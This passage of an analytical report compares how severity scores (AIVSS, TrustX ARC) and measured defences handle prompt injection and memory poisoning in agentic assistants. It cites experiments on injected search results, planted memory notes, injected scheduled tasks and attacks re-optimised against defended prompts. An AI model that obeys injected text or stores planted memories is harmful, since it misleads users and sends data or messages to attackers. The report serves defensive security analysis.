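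The graph can also represent spread over time. The method doesn't allow loops, so when agents feed results back to each other, it replaces each agent with one copy per round. An assessor could represent memory in a similar way, with one copy of the assistant for each day and an arrow from each copy to the next.

If the copy for day 1 fails, day 2 gets a penalty of 15 points. By day 30, one failed copy and 28 blocked copies are upstream, so the penalty is 15 + 28 × 5 = 155 points. Unlike the Persistence rating in AIVSS, this penalty grows the longer the compromise lasts, but it soon becomes much larger than the agent's own score. The method also requires a fixed limit on the number of rounds, and a memory that never expires has no natural limit.

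### What the simulation tested

*Recursive Governance* tested its method on a simulated inventory of 17 agents with 15 connections, without running any language models. The simulation made a trade-executing agent fail. The system then blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running.

The paper acknowledges that the blocking rule guarantees this result. The simulation therefore shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but it doesn't show that real compromises follow the arrows or stop where the arrows end.

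The paper also proposes a monitor that compares an agent's stated reasoning with an approved baseline, to detect changes that don't show in its outputs. In the simulation, the monitor flagged only the failed agent and the six blocked ones. However, the simulation had inserted the changes into exactly those seven agents, so this result isn't evidence that an upstream failure alters the reasoning of downstream agents.

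Blocking every dependent agent is a sensible precaution when one of them can make payments, but it can be disruptive. A single failure took seven of the 17 agents out of service. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company might be able to do so by making an agent near the start of the chain fail its test, without compromising the payment agent.

### Measuring what reaches the next step

The blocking rule treats every connection as if it always passed on a compromise. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, measured how much of an attack gets through. They consider CVSS suitable for ordinary security flaws but argue that it is not sufficient when a weakness in one component can harm a user through another part of the system.

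The test used AIRA, an NVIDIA research assistant that writes reports based on a user's documents and the web. AIRA summarises the sources it finds, revises the summary using further searches, and formats the final report. It always follows these steps in the same order, which makes an attack easier to trace.

The researchers inserted hostile text at one point in the workflow and measured its effect at three later points. For indirect attacks, they added the text to AIRA's search results, so they didn't have to create a document that the search would find. This let them learn about the later steps, and not just the search, from a failed attack. For direct attacks, they put the text in the user's request.

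The tests covered 22 threats, including phishing links, biased medical advice and false financial figures. Each had 21 attack texts, and the researchers ran each text five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored the effect from 0 to 1 in the first summary, the revised summary and the final report, which gave 6,930 measurements.

For indirect attacks, the average score fell from 0.38 in the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The paper says the two later steps reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but these figures appear to be the percentages of risk that remained after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17. For direct attacks, the average rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. The later steps presumably gave little protection because they kept working on what the user had asked for.

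This rise is too small to support much of a conclusion, though Ghosh and colleagues describe it as amplification. A language model did much of the scoring. In a sample of 99 final reports, its scores matched human ratings exactly 76.8% of the time and averaged 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the human ratings. The fall for indirect attacks is much larger and probably reflects a real difference.

The averages also hide successful attacks, since at least one attack succeeded for 19 of the 22 threats. One of the three exceptions was an instruction to copy the attack text from step to step, the closest thing in the study to a computer worm. The researchers measured that threat by text similarity, so a paraphrase that kept spreading might have scored low.

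They then added an instruction to the last step not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. This roughly halved the average score for a small group of threats, but at least one attack still succeeded for each threat.

These results apply only to attacks that have already reached the search results, so they don't give the probability of a complete attack on AIRA. The study also couldn't measure spread through sent emails or changed files, because AIRA's tools could only search and read.

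The study also didn't measure spread over time. The threats classed as memory poisoning put false facts into the search results for one report, and the researchers didn't check whether those facts affected a later one. They plan future work on ways to detect corrupted long-term memory whose effects appear only after many exchanges.

For a further experiment, Ghosh and colleagues define a propagation rate as the share of steps where an attack succeeds. With three steps, an attack that affects both summaries but not the final report has a rate of 2/3. An attack that appears only in the final report has a rate of 1/3, even though it is the one that reaches the user. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the result for the last step.

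A tester could adapt this rate to memory by counting sessions instead of steps. If a planted note changed the assistant's behaviour in 12 of the next 40 sessions, the rate would be 0.3. This would show how the compromise spreads over time within a single assistant, which Multi-Agent does not cover.

### What each method has to know in advance

The three methods depend on different information, and a new connection affects each of them differently.

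| | AIVSS | Recursive Governance | Ghosh and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A known flaw, and a judgement of what the agent can reach | A complete list of which agents depend on which | Access to the system's internal steps, a list of threats and suitable attack texts |
| How it treats a connection | As part of the impact and factor ratings | As certain to pass on a failure | As something to measure |
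| After a new connection | Someone has to score the flaw again | The graph changes once the system finds the connection | Someone has to test the new path |

Suppose the company connects its mail assistant to the staff chat service. The AIVSS score may not change, because the formula can't record the extra route if the downstream impacts were already High and Multi-Agent was already 1.

The graph can show how a compromise spreads, but only through connections the system has detected. *Recursive Governance* finds dependencies by scanning agents' configuration files, both when they change and on a schedule. This should work for connections that developers declare. But Adversa AI warns that agents also form links to new tools, data sources and other agents while running. The attack itself may create a link, as when an injected document made OpenClaw add a chat channel that the attacker controlled.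 Until the system detects the new link, it will wrongly treat the agents at the other end as unaffected.

A connection through shared memory is particularly easy to miss. If one agent writes a note and another reads it three days later, neither has called the other, and their configuration files may show only that both use the same database. The graph still needs an arrow between the two agents. Ghosh and colleagues treat memory, tools and people as points in the workflow, so a tester using their approach could insert a false record into the memory and see which agents it affects.

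Each new path requires more testing because the earlier results for AIRA don't cover it, although results for unchanged steps may remain useful. An agent that chooses its own tools is also harder to test than AIRA because it may take a different path on every run.

An organisation could use a graph to decide which paths to test, then use the results to estimate how often a compromise gets through. In the purchasing example, suppose hostile text passes from the mail assistant to the planning agent in 40% of tests, and from there to the payment agent in 20% of those cases, so that it reaches the payment agent in 8% of all tests. After a confirmed compromise, the company might still want to block both agents. Before one happens, it could use the 8% figure to help decide whether payments need a person's approval, and repeat the tests to see whether a filter between the first two agents had lowered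 the figure.

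## When memory or schedules are restricted, how much does the risk fall, and does the score show it?

An organisation that can't stop every injection can still limit which agent features a successful one can use. It can switch off long-term memory, forbid unattended runs, or keep both and add controls. Each option makes the agent less convenient to use, so the organisation needs to know how much risk it removes.

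### One assistant in four configurations

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their mail and calendar and can send mail to colleagues, but not outside the company. In configuration A, the assistant remembers only the current session, and a person approves every message it sends. Configuration B adds long-term memory. C instead adds a daily task that sends messages with nobody present. D adds both.

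The flaw is the same in all four, namely that the assistant follows instructions in the mail it reads. All of the following inputs are stipulated, not measured:

- **CVSS base score:** 6.0, with a public proof of concept (a threat multiplier of 0.97) and no mitigation.
- **AIVSS factors that stay the same:** Language is 1. Tools, Context, Non-determinism and Opacity are 0.5 each. Identity, Multi-agent and Self-modification are 0.
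- **AIVSS factors that change:** Autonomy is 0 in A and B and 1 in C and D. Persistence is 0.5 in A and C and 1 in B and D.
- **Exposure:** The user opens two sessions a day, one in five of them retrieves a planted note, an injected task runs once a day, and 60 days pass before somebody removes everything.

For D, the factors add up to 5.0 and the AIVSS score is 6.0 + (10 − 6.0) × 0.50 × 0.97 = 7.94, which rounds to 7.9. The last row of the table shows how many times one successful injection can influence the assistant, using the formula from the discussion of scheduled tasks.

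| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unattended scheduled sends | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIVSS score | 7.4 (High) | 7.6 (High) | 7.7 (High) | 7.9 (High) |
| TrustX ARC tier | Medium | High | High | High |
| Occasions | 1 | 25 | 61 | 85 |

Removing both capabilities from D cuts the occasions from 85 to 1, but the AIVSS score falls by only half a point and stays in the High band. Under OWASP's guidance on severity bands, all four configurations therefore count as equally urgent.

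The TrustX ARC tier falls only if the company removes both capabilities, because a score of 3 on any one dimension puts an agent in the High tier. B gets a 3 for long-term memory, and C gets a 3 for running without oversight. A is Medium only if no other dimension scores 3. If the mailbox contains regulated data, A is also High, and restricting memory or schedules can't change the tier. Similarly, Liu and colleagues describe a document assistant that moves from Medium to High when it gains memory across sessions and works with regulated data, though either change alone would have been enough.

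The number of occasions doesn't measure harm either. In B, a person still approves every message, so a planted note can mislead the user or produce a bad draft but can't get a message sent without approval. In C, the injected instruction can make the agent send a message on each of 60 days. But those 60 occasions arise only if the injection creates or changes a scheduled task, and there is little evidence on how often that happens.

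### Could the base score make up the difference?

A defender of AIVSS could object that the four configurations should not share a base score. The CVSS base score depends partly on whether a user has to act for the attack to work, and someone has to approve the message in A but not in C. A planted note is also a loss of integrity, which doesn't occur in A. An assessor could therefore raise the base score for B, C and D before adding any agent factors.

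This is a reasonable way to score C, where the attack has become easier. But for the result to reach Critical, the base would have to rise from 6.0 to 8.0 for D, 8.2 for C and 8.3 for B. Two assessors who agree on every agent factor could then rate the same assistant 7.9 or 9.0, depending on whether they counted memory and schedules in the base.

Raising the base for memory also counts memory twice, because Persistence raises the score again. The higher base doesn't reflect how long the compromise lasts. If the company checked memories and tasks more often and cut the time to clean-up from 60 days to six, the occasions in D would fall from 85 to about nine, but the score would not change with either base.

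### A claim of mitigation lowers the score more

AIVSS multiplies the whole score by 0.67 for strong mitigation. If the company keeps memory writes and scheduled tasks in D and claims strong mitigation, the score falls from 7.9 to 5.3, which is Medium. Removing both capabilities lowers it only to 7.4.

Even the partial mitigation factor of 0.83 lowers D to 6.6. OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes measures that nobody has validated against realistic attacks. A company can therefore get a lower score by citing an untested filter than by switching off memory and unattended sends. OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated measures, but that instruction is hard to reconcile with a category that includes unvalidated ones.

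OWASP's advice on severity bands makes this worse, because it says that differences across a band boundary are meaningful and should affect priorities. Someone who follows it will ignore the drop from 7.9 to 7.4 and act on the drop from 7.9 to 6.6, although the first reflects a definite change to the product and the second may reflect very little change.

Whether a claim of mitigation is justified depends on which control is used. Researchers have tested several controls, mostly for memory, and the results vary too much for a single multiplier to represent them.

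### Requiring the user's consent to a memory write

The most direct control is to let the agent store something only when the user has asked for it. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that carry over into later sessions, includes this rule in one of the three defences it tests. The system prompt requires an explicit instruction from the user in the current turn before the agent changes stored preferences, recurring schedules or default routings. But the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that enforces the rule. A confirmation enforced by the surrounding software would not have this weakness.

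Pulipaka and colleagues measured how well instructions of this kind protect memory. They tried four versions:

- **Plain warning:** The system prompt tells the model not to form memories because outside content asks it to.
- **Optimised warning:** An automated process refines the wording against attacks that got past earlier versions.
- **Marking:** Labels surround outside content, and a strict reminder tells the model not to form memories from it.
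- **Warning and marking:** This combines the plain warning with labels.

The table shows how often each model stored a planted note aimed at a harmful action. In cells with two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second is for a version the researchers re-optimised with access to the defended prompt. "None" means that the model stored no notes from either version.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Warning and marking |
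|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83.5% / 56.0% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 70.0% / 59.5% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.5% / 69.5% | 2.0% / 7.0% | 2.0% / 1.5% | 1.5% / 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | None | None | None | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 53.0% / 73.0% | 2.5% / 37.5% | 1.0% / 1.5% | 2.5% / 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 66.0% / 74.5% | 0.0% / 4.0% | 40.5% / 22.0% | 28.0% / 14.5% |

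The same sentence in a system prompt stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly protected GPT-5.5. The optimised warning seemed to protect Kimi almost completely until the attacker adapted to it. Kimi's storage rate for planted preferences then rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. In several cells the adapted attack did worse than the original, so the search evidently didn't always find the best attack, and a more skilled attacker might exceed both figures.

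In the example assistant, a planted note leads to 24 later occasions. If GPT-5.5 stores 91.5% of such notes, each hostile document produces about 22 later occasions on average. The optimised warning lowers this average to 1.7 against the adapted attack. On Kimi, the same defence lowers it only from about 19 to 9. Persistence is 1 in all these cases, so the assessor can record the difference only by choosing among the three mitigation levels.

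The warnings seem to interfere little with legitimate saving. With either warning in place, every model still saved what users directly asked it to save. The researchers don't report a similar check for useful details an assistant might pick up on its own from a document, and a strict rule would block those. Their tests also had no human users, so the results don't show how often people would approve a harmless-looking note about a preferred supplier.

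### What a filter can't see

Another approach is to inspect each memory and reject the suspicious ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this on Aegis, his own company's memory product. He took 120 questions from an established memory benchmark and added three false memories for each. The false memories were ordinary sentences with a wrong fact, such as a user having 15 playlists instead of 20. They contained no instructions, and he did not try to optimise them.

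Aegis's filter rejected none of the 360 false memories, which made up about 1.2% of the store, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. In a separate test, the filter had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections while flagging only 1.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-sounding words. It missed the false memories because nothing in their wording was suspicious. To reject the playlist entry, it would have had to check how many playlists the user had.

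*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes a similar failure of defenses against MINJA, the attack that corrupts an agent's memory through ordinary questions. MINJA's developers found that moderation and memory cleaning didn't stop it. They attributed this to the plausible reasoning in its prompts.

Filters do better when the attack is easier to recognise. In Gao's tests, poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal in ten undefended agents. Memory sanitization lowered the rate to 27% overall, ranging from 8% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the hardest. It had little apparent effect on accuracy without poisoned memories, which was 93%, compared with 91% to 97% for the undefended agents.

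### Forcepoint's proposal to score each memory

Forcepoint's proposal to store a risk score with each memory is a finer-grained version of the filter. It comes from a vendor of security products and has no measured results behind it. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, describes five signals:

- **Source:** An internal knowledge base is low risk, a service such as Slack or GitHub is medium, and an unknown web page is high.
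- **Lasting instructions:** Phrases such as "from now on" add 30 points.
- **New contacts:** A domain, address or vendor that the organisation hasn't dealt with before adds 30.
- **Contradiction:** A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and the new entry waits for the user to confirm it.
- **Sensitive subjects:** Payment instructions, bank details, security contacts and similar topics add 20.

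The system stores the score with the memory's source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it. It can then reject a high-scoring memory, quarantine it, ask the user about it or mark it as untrusted. In Forcepoint's travel-disruption scenario, the note that names the fake booking provider has a risk score of 70.

The contradiction check has an advantage over Karunanidhi's filter because it compares a new memory with what the assistant has already stored. It might detect that the user had 20 playlists yesterday and 15 today. But it would also block a genuine correction, and it can't help with the first memory on a subject.

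Faizan's demonstration program uses simpler rules than the proposal. It adds 25 points for each of several word patterns and 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory, and it doesn't rely on any memory that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed note to "contact Maria about the budget" scores 50, because "contact" is one of the listed words. A false note that the budget meeting is on Thursday scores 25 and passes. Faizan presents the program as a concept, not a finished product, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on the chosen words and threshold.

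Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had a language model score each memory from 0 to 100 for how malicious it looked, and varied the score at which the system blocked it. The attacks disguised their origin, for example by getting the agent to restate hostile text in its own words. The test used three models, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
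|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 85% | 19% |
| 50 | 89% | 22% |
| 75 | All | 26% |
| 100 | All | 56% |

No threshold stopped all the attacks without also blocking all the legitimate actions. A threshold of 75 would still be worth having, since it halved the attacks' success rate without blocking any legitimate actions in the test. Forcepoint's proposal also uses the memory's source, which Louck's judge didn't, so these figures don't show how well the proposal would work. They do suggest that it would have to rely heavily on the recorded source.

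### Using a memory's origin

A system can use a recorded origin to decide which memories the assistant sees or what it may do with them. Karunanidhi tested the first option. Aegis ranks memories mainly by adding two weighted terms, one for similarity to the user's question and one for how far the system trusts the channel the memory came through. The user's own conversation has a trust value of 0.7 and outside content has 0. With the smaller terms equal, an outside memory outranks one from the user if its advantage in similarity is greater than:

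(trust weight × 0.7) ÷ similarity weight

With the product's default weights, this is 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions. The defence therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. In a version where much of the harmless but irrelevant content was also labelled untrusted, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. He calls this an upper bound because the defence also removed distractions.

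When the correct answers themselves came from outside, the stronger setting lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% even without an attack, because outside memories could no longer compete with anything the user had said. The company's mail assistant would have much the same problem, since meeting times and suppliers' details mostly arrive in messages from other people. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted sources, but he hasn't built or tested this.

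Louck takes the second option and leaves outside memories readable while restricting what they can cause. The system records each memory's origin when it stores it, and anything derived from outside content stays labelled untrusted, even after the agent summarises it. An untrusted memory can't determine the recipient of a message or the payee of a transfer unless two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and becomes invalid if the recipient or amount changes.

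He compared this with three other types of defence on eight models. The first column shows results for attacks in their original form. The second shows results for attacks whose origin was hidden by the agent's own summary, by a trusted tool that repeated them, or by several planted memories that agreed with each other.

| Defence | Original attack succeeded | Disguised attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
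| None | 84% | 68% |
| Score the content | 0% | 68% |
| Trace what the memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Control permissions within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Record the origin and restrict actions | 0% | 0% |

All five versions, including the undefended agent, allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate set of tests, the agents completed 96% of tasks with the option of confirmation and 77% without it.

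The attack success rate was zero per cent because a fixed rule blocks the action whatever the model outputs. The rule works only if the origin labels are correct, which Louck assumes. He also designed both the defence and the benchmark, but the defence also blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks, which had succeeded 38% of the time against undefended agents.

In configuration D, suppose a stranger has used an email to plant a note telling the assistant to copy the weekly report to a colleague. When the nightly task runs, the assistant can read the note but can't use the address without confirmation, so the message waits until morning. Messages whose recipients came from the user still go out. The company loses unattended sending only when the recipient came from outside text, which is a much smaller loss than switching the schedule off.

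As Louck says, the defence doesn't stop a false memory from influencing an answer. Karunanidhi's wrong facts would still reach the user, who might act on them. A company that relied only on recorded origin would be well protected against misdirected messages but would have little protection against bad information.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of the mail an assistant reads is harmless, so users face a defence's drawbacks every day but rarely benefit from it. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured those drawbacks for four memory defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. He asked 255 questions about the conversations and ran each condition three times.

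- **A filter for known injection phrases** never blocked anything.
- **A check that each entry came from the user** never blocked anything either.
- **A language model that looked for suspicious messages** blocked nine of 2,250.
- **A language model that checked memories on retrieval** dropped 2.2% of those it judged, which removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions.

In a blind audit of 50 memories that the last defence had dropped, only two contained anything that justified dropping them. None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four together used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers usually charge for.

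These drawbacks are small enough that a company could reasonably accept them. But the conversations had no labels for origin, so the software treated every message as coming from the user and the origin check had nothing to reject. The check's lack of drawbacks in this test is therefore weak evidence about a mail assistant, for which Karunanidhi's results suggest that a badly designed origin rule can have severe drawbacks. Bhowmik also cites an earlier test in which false alarms from a prompt injection detector lowered an agent's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

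AIVSS doesn't measure how much less useful an agent becomes when its memory or schedules are restricted, and a severity score doesn't need to. A company that chooses controls by how far they lower the score will still need to measure usefulness separately.

### Expiry and clean-up

Expiry limits how long a planted memory can last unnoticed. If the company deletes each memory in D after seven days, the number of later occasions from memory falls from 24 to about three. The total falls only from 85 to 64, because the injected task still runs for 60 days. If scheduled tasks also stop after a week unless the user renews them, the total falls to about 11.

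Waiting without deleting anything doesn't seem to reduce the risk. In Louck's tests, attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight other sessions between the planting and the attempt. No published study appears to compare expiry periods, so a company would have to weigh shorter exposure against the annoyance of an assistant that forgets its users' preferences every week. It could limit this annoyance by keeping what users entered themselves and deleting only what came from outside, which again requires recording where each entry came from.

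Expiry also fails if an injected task rewrites the memory after each deletion, as the OpenClaw demonstration did with the agent's identity file. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) proposes a defence for this type of agent called DASGuard, which searches sensitive local files for text that looks like instructions, checks whether each passage came from a trusted source, and removes any that nobody authorised. DASGuard could shorten an attack that expiry would leave running, but only if it searches every place from which the text can return.

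Neither AIVSS nor TrustX ARC would change configuration D's score for these restrictions, because the assistant would still have long-term memory and unattended sends. This would be true even if nothing planted in its memory could last more than a week.

### Controls on schedules

If a person has to approve every new or changed task and always rejects the injected ones, the occasions in C fall from 61 to 1 and those in D from 85 to 25. The AIVSS scores stay the same because the approved task still sends messages without supervision. The task still reads new mail every day, so an attacker can attempt a new injection as often as before. Approval works only if the person can see where the task's details came from, as in the health-check scenario.

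*VeriGrey* (2026) includes a small, unintended test of an agent without a scheduler. Researchers used an automated tool to generate attacks on Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. One goal was to add a recurring job that would download and run a program. None of the attacks achieved this, because the scheduling software wasn't installed and none got the agent to install it. In one case, though, the agent downloaded and ran the program once, so the lack of a scheduler prevented only the repeated runs.

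The same researchers tried a filter that restricts which tools the agent can use. It prevented many attacks, but their attack tool still achieved five of its goals, and they describe filtering as a partial fix.

Limits on tools suit unattended runs better than ordinary conversations. *APEX* (2026) explains that nobody can write rules in advance for every open-ended request, and that rules strict enough to be safe also forbid things the user wanted. But a scheduled task does roughly the same thing every day. A morning summary has to read mail and calendar entries and send one message to its owner. The company could allow only those actions, which would prevent the task from writing to memory, creating other tasks or emailing colleagues. An injected instruction could still distort the summary, but it couldn't spread to a colleague's assistant or plant a note for later.

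*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's precisely timed jobs, unlike its heartbeat, can run in sessions isolated from the main conversation. Running a task that reads strangers' text in an isolated session would keep that text out of the user's next conversation, provided the task can't write to shared memory.

If narrower permissions let the assistant act alone only in non-critical work, an assessor could lower Autonomy in D from 1 to 0.5. The score would fall from 7.9 to 7.7. In TrustX ARC, D would still have long-term memory and an unsupervised run, either of which is enough for the High tier.

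### Why ChatGPT agent launched without memory

OpenAI disabled memory when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), the company did this to reduce the risk that a prompt injection would extract data from memory, and it might revisit the decision.

The stated concern was that attackers could steal what was already in memory, not that they could plant false notes there. Switching memory off presumably prevented both. The decision shows that a vendor considered memory risky enough to withhold a feature its chat product already had.

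OpenAI's tests help explain the caution. When using its visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases. It resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts to steal data it had to fetch first. It did slightly worse on both than an earlier OpenAI agent based on the o3 model. The figures measure the model without the product's other protections, but they suggest that the model alone could not have kept a store of personal details safe.

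OpenAI also restricted unattended work. When the agent was using a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, Watch Mode paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that needed it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before at least 99.9% of critical ones such as payments. Watch Mode would have made a nightly task that sends email impossible, so this restriction limits a product built around schedules far more.

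Vendors have since become more willing to combine these capabilities. For example, Anthropic connected its chat product's memory with Cowork's. Anthropic's users can turn memory off, so each customer now makes part of the decision that OpenAI made for everyone in 2025.

The scorecard in Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* gives credit for withheld memory. It rates each part of the product that an attacker could use on a scale up to 4. Memory gets 1, with a note that OpenAI had disabled it at launch, while user input and external data get 2 each. Because memory has its own row, readers can see the restriction's effect and would notice if a later version of the product reversed it. In AIVSS, the same restriction would lower Persistence from 1 to 0.5, which would take 0.2 off the score of a flaw like the one in the example.
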